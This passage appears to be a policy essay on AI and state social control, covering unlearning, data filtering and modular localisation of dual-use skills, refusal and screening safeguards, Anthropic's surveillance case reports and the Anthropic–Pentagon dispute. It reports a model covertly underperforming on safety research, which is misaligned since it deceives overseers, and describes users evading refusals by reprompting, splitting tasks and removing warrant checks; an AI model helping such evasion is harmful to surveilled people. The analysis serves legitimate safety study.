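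*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that soldiers and police restrain a government even when they obey. A government can't treat them too badly, or do too much harm to the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automating their work weakens that restraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a dictator builds an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots that put down any uprising.

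Automating enforcement would take far broader ability than the IJOP has. An officer finds a farmhouse, talks to a frightened family, judges whether their story makes sense, searches a phone and perhaps drags someone to a car. A machine that can do all but one of these tasks still needs a human for the last one, and that human can refuse. AI has to replace whole jobs, including those of the people who repair the machines, to remove this check completely.

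But the check can weaken long before that. Suppose a city has 10,000 police officers, of whom 500 would shoot at a peaceful crowd. If it takes 2,000 officers to clear the main square, a ruler who orders a massacre will fail. If drones, cameras and automated dispatch cut the number needed to 400, he can choose them all from the 500. He no longer needs the consent of the other 9,500, even though no machine has replaced a whole job. Narrow tools could be enough for this. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after buying face recognition, though that doesn't show that the forces became more willing to use violence.

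### Whether a ruler could do without them

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. An AI agent can't go to prison and has no feelings for a state to manipulate, so the usual ways of controlling subordinates don't apply to it. It might break the law or undermine the regime, and its "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. AI would also leave the state with many redundant and angry citizens.

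No test fully reproduces an uprising, though a ruler might reasonably argue that he wants obedience rather than loyalty, and that he can test a machine a thousand times before he relies on it, which he can't do with a general. Copies of one model also tend to share their faults, so a thousand copies might all misread the same order, which a thousand officers will rarely do. If that happened, a ruler who had dismissed his officers would have nobody left to step in.

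The ruler would also depend on whoever trains, updates and repairs the systems. These people would inherit the officers' power to refuse and, worse for him, could build the systems to obey them. But there would be few of them, so he could pay them and watch them closely. Outsiders are also a danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's military power, not just disable it.

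Physical force is the most obvious obstacle. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who want to complain to Beijing about officials seizing their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the government receives their messages and train bookings. They have tried to travel to Beijing 20 times in the past few years, and masked men have grabbed them, often before they set out. The authorities used surveillance to learn when to act, but they needed men to stop the family. Police in the city of Jiujiang have more than 560 drones, but Ryan and colleagues describe them as tools for reconnaissance, not arrest.

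Some control works without physical force. A man named Alim told Human Rights Watch that after his release from detention, an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall in Xinjiang. The police took him to the station and advised him to avoid public places. After a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks. Nobody had to guard his door, but he stayed there because the police had come when the first alarm sounded.

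This also limits what a government can buy. PRIO points out that China's system rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, and argues that ready-made surveillance packages offer a shortcut to governments without such a network. Xinjiang suggests that this shortcut is only partial, because a government that buys the system still has to find people who will respond to its alarms.

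Enforcement therefore requires more general ability from AI systems when fewer people will cooperate. If-then rules were enough to control a region when 200,000 officials were making house visits. A ruler whom nobody would obey would need machines that could talk, judge, use force and repair one another. Those machines may need about as much general ability as the people they replaced.

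## Removing a skill from a model

Security services already use general models to profile dissidents and program phone surveillance, although nobody designed the models for that. A developer who wanted to sell a capable model without these skills would have to remove them or keep the model from learning them. Researchers try to do this in three main ways. Unlearning alters a model after training. Data filtering removes chosen texts before training. Localisation confines what the model learns from those texts to a part of the network that the developer can delete later.

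Most of the experiments concern biology, medicine and other subjects that matter for weapons, so they apply to social control skills only by analogy. All three methods require deciding which texts teach the unwanted ability, and how far the analogy holds depends largely on that step.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning requires two collections of text. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set represents everything else. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the forget set less probable, whereas ordinary training makes the next word in a text more probable. Barez, Fu and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that gradient ascent tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for any change in how the model handles the retain set.

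Another common method, representation misdirection (RMU), works on the network's internal activity. Each layer of the network turns a passage into a vector. Let h(x) be the vector that one chosen layer now produces for passage x, h₀(x) the vector it produced before unlearning, and r a fixed random vector. In simplified form, RMU changes the parameters to reduce

|h(x_f) − r|² + α |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²,

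where x_f is a passage from the forget set, x_r is one from the retain set, and α sets how much the second part counts. The first part pushes the model's processing of forbidden passages towards noise. The second holds its processing of everything else steady. Later layers then receive something close to noise when a question touches the forbidden subject, and the answers get worse.

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of academics released RMU together with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but fairly harmless in itself. Each has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. Since then, the usual goal has been to lower a model's WMDP score towards 25% without changing its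 scores on ordinary exams.

Several methods can remove a skill from a model, but unlearned knowledge often returns after further training. Barez and colleagues think this happens because the methods typically mask an ability without changing most of the mechanisms that produce it. Most unlearning has failed to meet the strict definition of removal, which requires a lasting loss, even on the subjects best suited to it.

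### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned a skill can't recover it and would have to learn it from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on the full data.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter can work in two stages. First, a program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further review. A small language model can then judge whether each remaining document is really about the unwanted subject, so that advice to cover your cough stays in even though it mentions pathogens. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the second stage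 and removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8.4% of documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that hides the answer options. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood.

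O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone able to run a hundred steps of training could probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. Someone teaching a model to persuade would not face that obstacle, because they could collect speeches, adverts and arguments from the internet for almost nothing.

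Filters can also remove only parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes models trained on documents with medical words and phrases removed. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, the neighbouring subject, and not noticeably worse in more distant ones. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text equally well. To match a model trained with whole documents removed, it needed about 1/30.

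The newest result combines filtering with something like unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also applied gradient ascent to medical knowledge at intervals throughout pre-training. Compared with filtering alone, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. So durable removal of a subject like medicine now looks achievable, at least in small models.

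### Confining a subject to one part of the network

Filtering leaves a developer with a single model that lacks the subject for everyone, including doctors and vaccine researchers. Localisation avoids this. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and then treat three kinds of text differently during training:

- When a text carries the label "biology", the whole network predicts the next word, but only the reserved part learns from the result.
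- When a text carries a different label, the developer switches the reserved part off and the rest of the network learns.
- When a text has no label, the whole network predicts and learns as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Shilov and colleagues did this with a model of 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The model then needed about seven times as much further training to regain its knowledge of biology as a model treated with RMU. It needed as much as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 5% or 6%.

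Localisation can also work when some labels are missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and hid the labels on a fifth of the Spanish text. Outside the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000, less than 1% as many. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part. The method may work less well for persuasion, because a persuasive paragraph may differ very little from an informative one, while Spanish is easy to tell from English.

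*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The research company AE Studio developed the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM gives each dual-use subject its own removable module. The researchers chose virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Their main model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million for each subject.

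With four modules that can each be switched on or off, one training run yields 16 configurations. Filtering the training data would take a separate run for each. A hospital laboratory could use a model with virology but not cybersecurity, and a bank could use one with cybersecurity but not virology. Roland and colleagues tested the configurations with zero, one or all four modules on. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the modules did not interfere with one another when all four were on.

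Success at removing a skill can be measured by the compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to predict a kind of text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 0 would mean that the model had learned nothing. In a small test with children's stories, one topic scored 0.99 with its module on, while a topic whose module was off scored 0.61. The lower score could mean that the model still knew a lot about the topic, as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through its training. It could also reflect general knowledge of English, which accounts for most of a model's ability to predict a story about, say, a deadline. The ratio doesn't show how much of what remains is knowledge of the topic and how much is grammar.

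This matters more for a skill than for a subject. A model that has never seen the stock phrases of campaign speeches might predict the next word of one badly and still persuade people well in its own words.

Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between "on" and "off" grew with size, but they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They also caution that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models or used it in any version of Claude, and that the scores measure text prediction, not performance on real tasks. It is also unknown whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

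### From subjects to skills

A few researchers have tried to remove a skill rather than knowledge of a subject. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) targeted school mathematics, Python programming and the understanding of particular languages. Its best method usually cut performance on the targeted skill by over 80%, and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%.

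Li and colleagues' method blocks a skill without removing it from the model. They ran sample problems through the model, recorded the activity inside one layer, and drew a box around the region where that activity fell. When the activity for a new question falls in the box, the system replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid. Because the skill is still in the network, a user who has the model itself could bypass the block.

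Li and colleagues' comparison with an older method is better evidence on whether skills can be separated. That method, described in *Dissecting Language Models*, deletes the neurons that matter more for an unwanted skill than for the rest. When they used it to remove mathematics, the model could still program. When they tried to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They suspect that the two skills share neurons. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used further training to cut a model's score on one programming test to zero while trying to preserve mathematics, so the older method may be partly to blame for the failure.

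Mathematics and programming are also much easier to specify than persuasion because each has large collections of problems with checkable answers. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) warns that deleting neurons can remove an ability only when that ability is "neatly captured by a dataset", and Li and colleagues report a similar limit on their method.

The closest attempt to remove a skill at social control concerns deception. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes training two reasoning models to stop affirming false claims in situations that had led them to do so. The preferred version, which trains a model on its own edited reasoning, cut deceptive answers to a few per cent or less. A cruder version, which trained on correct answers without any reasoning, also worked, but one model learned to skip its reasoning. Its score on school mathematics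 fell from 94% to 37%, a loss that testing only for deception would not have revealed.

Even the better version removes a tendency rather than a skill. A model that no longer affirms false claims can still persuade people with true ones, and much of models' persuasiveness comes from accurate information.

### Trying to write the list

If a developer wants to filter out persuasion, the identification of people and the prevention of protest, someone has to list which texts to remove. The table is a first attempt at such a list.

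| Skill | Texts that clearly belong on the list | Texts that teach much the same thing | Harmless work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Propaganda manuals, campaign speeches, sales scripts | Editorials, legal arguments, textbooks that correct common mistakes | Teaching, customer service, health advice |
| Identifying people | Guides to unmasking anonymous users | Family histories, fraud reports, studies of unsigned manuscripts | Web search, merging duplicate customer records |
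| Preventing a protest | Crowd-control manuals, instructions to censors | Guides to organising marches, festival plans, traffic notices | Event planning, emergency planning, running an online forum |

A classifier could probably find most of the texts that clearly belong on the list. Removing them would do little harm to the model's general ability, but it probably wouldn't achieve much, because a model can learn the same skills from the texts in the next column. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. Persuasion is far more common than those phrases, appearing in product reviews, job applications, letters to landlords and any novel in which one character talks another into something.

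Adding the second group of texts would make the filter more effective but also much more destructive. Biology made up 3.7% of Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia text, but a filter that caught all text written to change a reader's mind might remove a third of the internet. Rathi and Radford found that very aggressive filtering also weakens a model on the subjects the filter is meant to preserve, although larger models make up for some of the loss.

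A better classifier would not solve the problem of filtering out persuasive text, because even a perfect one would remove useful documents. A textbook chapter that anticipates a pupil's objections to evolution and answers them one by one is persuasive, and it is also good teaching. A better classifier would help more with biology. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was looking for, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were correct matches. A perfect filter would have spared the other 56%.

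Customer service also relies on skills that can be used for social control. To persuade an angry customer to wait two days for a refund, an assistant has to notice what she is upset about, acknowledge it and offer a reason she will accept. A model that the police use to persuade her to stay home on the day of a march needs the same skills.

Lermen and colleagues describe their identification method as a combination of "seemingly benign summarization, search and ranking tasks". They conclude that AI companies will struggle to detect and block such misuse. Removing the skill would be at least as hard, because a model that couldn't summarise, search or rank would have little commercial value.

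Guides to organising a march are the hardest item on the protest list to decide on. A guide that advises organisers to agree on a meeting place, find a speaker people trust and keep a second way to spread the word also shows the police what to target. Removing such guides would handicap organisers who use the model, while the police would still have their own experience.

Barez and colleagues explain why even a very good list might fail. Knowledge of a fact is often fairly localised, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless. Their examples include a model that rebuilds a security exploit from basic programming concepts. A model could identify the protest organiser behind an anonymous account in a similar way. It might have learned separately that nurses work night shifts, that a certain bus line serves one hospital and that people tend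 to reuse their favourite expressions, all from texts that don't mention surveillance. To prevent the model from combining these facts, the developer would have to remove some of them or weaken the model's ability to draw inferences, which is central to general ability.

Anthropic also cautions, in its account of GRAM, that some dual-use abilities might be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly". Roland and colleagues list this first among the limits of their method. Virology is an easier case than social control because most people who use a model never need virology, whereas nearly all of them need the model to explain or find something.

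*Deep Ignorance* offers a further reason to doubt that filtering would carry over to skill at persuasion. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models did not become durably less toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. Skill at persuasion doesn't quite fit either category, but it resembles a tendency because a model could learn it from almost any part of its training data.

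Even a successful filter would leave a model able to use information supplied in the prompt, which suits controllers particularly well. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Having to find the right passage first still puts a biologist at some disadvantage, but surveillance work usually starts from material the user already has, such as the posts of the accounts under suspicion. If a user pastes in 25 posts and asks for each author's politics, what the model remembers about those authors hardly matters.

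Some parts of control look removable. Detailed knowledge of how to intercept calls on a phone network has its own specialised vocabulary, like the cybersecurity papers in the GRAM experiment, and a developer could keep it in a module for telephone engineers. Facts about private individuals may also be removable, since Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most practical use of unlearning. Removing either would make a model somewhat less useful to a security service, but the model could still read, sort and write, which is most of what such services have used general models for.

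### An experiment on persuasion

The argument so far is by analogy, and an experiment could prove it wrong. There seems to be no published attempt to remove skill at persuasion or manipulation from a language model and check what else was lost, though the field is large and moves quickly. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this with profiling. Rathi and Radford have a similar motivation, as they want models that can help write good prose without helping to run disinformation campaigns, but they test the idea on medicine.

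An easy first step would be to check whether requests to persuade and requests to explain produce separate activity in an existing model. When Li and colleagues enlarged their box around the activity for mathematics questions, it held nearly all of those questions and none of the programming ones over a range of sizes. Researchers could draw the same kind of box around requests to persuade and see whether requests to explain fall inside it. If the two groups overlap almost completely, removing the skill is likely to be difficult. A clear gap would be encouraging but might reflect only the wording of the requests, so both groups should cover the same subjects in similar phrasing.

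The main experiment should use localisation, because it lets researchers compare one model with its persuasion module on and off. They could train one model's module on a narrow set of text, containing only campaign material, sales scripts, advertising and debate transcripts, and a second model's on a broader set that adds editorials, reviews and other argumentative writing. A third model should have a module trained on an equal amount of randomly chosen text, since removing any module may do some harm. The researchers would also have to sort the post-training examples in the same way, or the model could relearn persuasion from them.

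The model may be too small to persuade anyone. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, and holding a persuasive conversation is probably harder than guessing at an exam question. The small Llama model that moved opinions by about 6 points had 8 billion parameters, and Meta had trained it on far more text than was used for the models researchers built from scratch to test filtering and localisation. The researchers would first have to check that their model can persuade people with its module on.

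Real people would then talk to one version or the other about a policy, while a comparison group has no such conversation. Both versions should receive the same sheet of facts. Otherwise the version without the module might persuade less only because it has less information about politics. The researchers should try several instructions, count refusals separately and record what people do as well as what they think, for example by offering them a petition to sign.

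The number of participants depends on how large a loss the researchers want to detect. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 vary with a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), the usual formula for a comparison with 80% power gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 700

people per version to detect a fall of 3 points, which would be half of the small Llama model's effect. Detecting a fall of 1 point would take nine times as many, about 6,300. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000, so either is feasible.

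General ability needs two sets of tests. Mathematics, programming and science would show whether the model as a whole has got worse. The more demanding tests would cover the work that persuasion most resembles:

- teaching, measured by how well readers do on a quiz after an explanation
- settling a customer's complaint
- summarising both sides of a dispute fairly
- recognising manipulation in someone else's message

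The tests should include recognising manipulation, because Barez and colleagues warn that removing dangerous knowledge can leave a model unable to recognise the danger. A reasonable standard, set before testing, would be that the persuasion score falls by at least half and no other score falls by more than two percentage points.

Finally, the researchers would check whether the skill comes back. They would give the edited model and a model trained without the same texts equal further training, and compare how soon each reaches a normal level of persuasion. Testing every stage on people would be expensive, so they could screen most stages with a reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built, and test only a few on people. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), finds that the choice of target, retained data and recovery test affects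 reported results. The researchers should therefore publish all three choices before they start.

The narrow list will most likely change very little, because the model will have learned to persuade from everything else. The effect of the broad list is harder to predict. If persuasion fell by half and the quiz scores held steady, that would be the first good evidence that a developer can remove a control skill from a general model, and the general-skill view would need to be revised. If both fell, a developer could still remove persuasion, but only by making the model worse at teaching.

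A similar experiment on identification could have the model link anonymous accounts to the names of invented people. After developers try to remove that skill, the model should still pass tests of other abilities, such as merging duplicate customer records, where "J. Okafor, Leeds" and "Joy Okafor, LS6" may be the same person. The two tasks are so alike that it is hard to see how a developer could remove one skill and keep the other.

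## Limiting use when the skill stays in the model

A developer that can't remove a skill from a model can still try to keep people from using the model for social control. It can train the model to refuse such requests, and it can screen both requests and answers. It can also choose its customers, write limits into their contracts and close the accounts of users who break its rules.

In *Position* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues argue that developers should treat "capability control" as a goal separate from alignment. Alignment means making a model follow human intentions and values, which require different things in different contexts. Users exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold for every user and stated purpose, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier.

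Few tasks in social control suit a limit like that. A police office looking for a protest organiser may make the same request as a woman looking for the man who sends her anonymous threats, and a developer who blocked it for everyone would also deny her help. Whether to help depends on who is asking and why, and Siddiqui and colleagues don't want safeguards to rely on that kind of context.

They also answer the objection that knowledge in large models is too diffuse to remove without harming general reasoning. They say even imperfect controls increase the resources needed to reach a capability, and most attackers have limited resources. That reply is weaker for social control, where the attacker may be a state, but it still partly holds, because a single consultant did the work in Mali and many of the Chinese users seem to have worked for small local offices.

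### Refusals, filters and access

To train refusals, a developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, and hopes it will refuse similar requests. The model may also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission.

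Refusal training also leaves the skill in the model. Siddiqui and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, and say that how to certify a capability's absence is an unsolved problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had covertly done worse on some work, and linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. A low score on social control tasks may therefore reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

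Screening uses separate programs to classify requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block those that look harmful. These programs make mistakes too. Siddiqui and colleagues think that controlling what a model can connect to gives firmer guarantees. If a model can reach phone records only through a gateway that requires a valid court order, a clever prompt won't get round that requirement.

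But whoever runs the system can remove the gateway. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. Anthropic reports that the user in Mali asked to have the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. That check is now off by default.

Developers can also limit access. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere, although some users in its surveillance cases hid their location with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. A developer could give customers different versions of a model. GRAM's removable modules might make this possible for subjects like virology. None of these measures works for an open model, because anyone can download its parameters, leave out the filters and train the refusals away.

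### What happened in Anthropic's cases

All of these limits failed at least partly in the surveillance operations that Anthropic described in September 2026.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What it did anyway | Effect of closing the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants in Syria | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale | Wrote messages, translated replies, profiled possible recruits | Ended the use of Claude |
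| "Stability maintenance" in China | A weekly report on unrest | Wrote guidance naming ten citizens after a new prompt | Ended the use of Claude |
| Two linked Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Wrote much of the surveillance software | Closed 16 accounts, but some tools were already in use |
| Iranian phishing and malware | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Built parts of the tools in smaller, ordinary-looking tasks | Ended the use of Claude |
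| Platform linked to S2T | No refusals in Anthropic's account | Classified social media users, wrote posts for fake personas | Stopped the work at the pilot stage |
| Phone interception in Mali | No refusals in Anthropic's account | Did most of the programming | Stopped further programming, but the platform still runs |

Claude was much more likely to refuse when the user stated the purpose openly. It would not profile people for the Iranian units, but it wrote many of the tools that let them do so. Anthropic says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese stability maintenance cases. In one, the user got past a refusal by prompting again, and in another, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

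Refusing nine in ten requests may not stop a user who can keep trying, because that user needs only one success. However, repeated refusals may draw attention to the account.

Closing accounts works best early on. Anthropic banned the account behind the S2T-linked platform during its pilot, and found no evidence that the later stages had been used against real people. In Mali the ban came too late to shut down the platform, because it runs on the agency's own computers with a local language model. Anthropic could only stop the consultant from using Claude to improve it.

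Users can also move elsewhere. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some had switched to open-source models when Claude's safeguards or account closures became too much trouble. None of the surveillance operations used Anthropic's most powerful models, so a somewhat weaker open model could probably do much of the same work. Companies that share information can more easily stop users from moving between them. For example, Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service.

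### Looking for combinations of tasks

The Iranian user who built phishing tools split the work into requests that each looked like ordinary web development. A login page, a form that saves what people type and a script that forwards it to a messaging app are each harmless alone, but together they can steal passwords. Profiling can be split just as easily into translating a post, working out where a photograph was taken and noting that the post's author is short of money.

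A filter that looks for words like "dissident" will miss a user who avoids them, and will also block a historian who uses them. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab suggest looking instead for a combination of four tasks: monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their political leanings.

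A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to surveillance operations. Each task appears in 80% of the surveillance accounts and 5% of the remaining accounts, independently of the other tasks.

| Rule for flagging an account | Surveillance accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One particular task | 80 | About 500,000 |
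| All four tasks | 41 | About 62 |

No company could have people review half a million accounts properly, but a small team could review about a hundred. However, the stricter rule misses 59 of the 100 operations instead of 20.

In practice, the four tasks are not independent in ordinary accounts. A journalist tracing a disinformation network, or an aid group looking for stranded families in a civil war, might do all four. If 1,000 ordinary accounts did so, only about 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to surveillance operations. Reviewers could still check a list of that length, but they would mostly be reading the work of people they should be protecting.

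Users can defeat the method by spreading tasks over several accounts. The Iranian phishing user had free accounts in 16 organisations, so a company would have to link accounts as well as tasks. It would also have to keep and analyse its customers' conversations, which is a form of surveillance, and a government could demand the records.

Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to warn entire communities targeted by these operations, in languages their members can read. Google and Apple already warn their own users about attacks by states, but people profiled with Claude may never have used it, so warning only its users could miss them. Community warnings would reduce the harm even when the company finds the operation too late to stop it.

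### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In those cases, the users broke Anthropic's rules and hid what they were doing. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, openly rejected the rules, and it has lawful authority to conduct military and intelligence operations.

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Claude Gov's monitoring system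 records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

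Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies.

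The Pentagon's case rests largely on who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael objected to terms that restricted the department more than the law does. He also said Anthropic had proposed exceptions to its limits that officials would have to request by phone in real time. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

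Voters can't remove the head of a company, which is a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. But "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does, and if Anthropic is right that the law has fallen behind, a contract may be the only limit until legislators act. That limit is weak because the Pentagon could break the terms without Anthropic's knowledge, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A developer's refusal to sell does little to prevent mass surveillance if a competitor's model is nearly as good.

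Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In the California case, the government later backed away from its claim that the company had access to deployed models, and argued mainly that it could not trust the company. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. It also found that Hegseth had no legal basis for the designation, because Congress wrote the law behind it to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

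Anthropic has so far lost a parallel case in Washington over a designation under a different law. The federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on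 Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Under the appeals court's ruling, a developer can still insist on limits like Anthropic's but risks exclusion from defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case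 because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.
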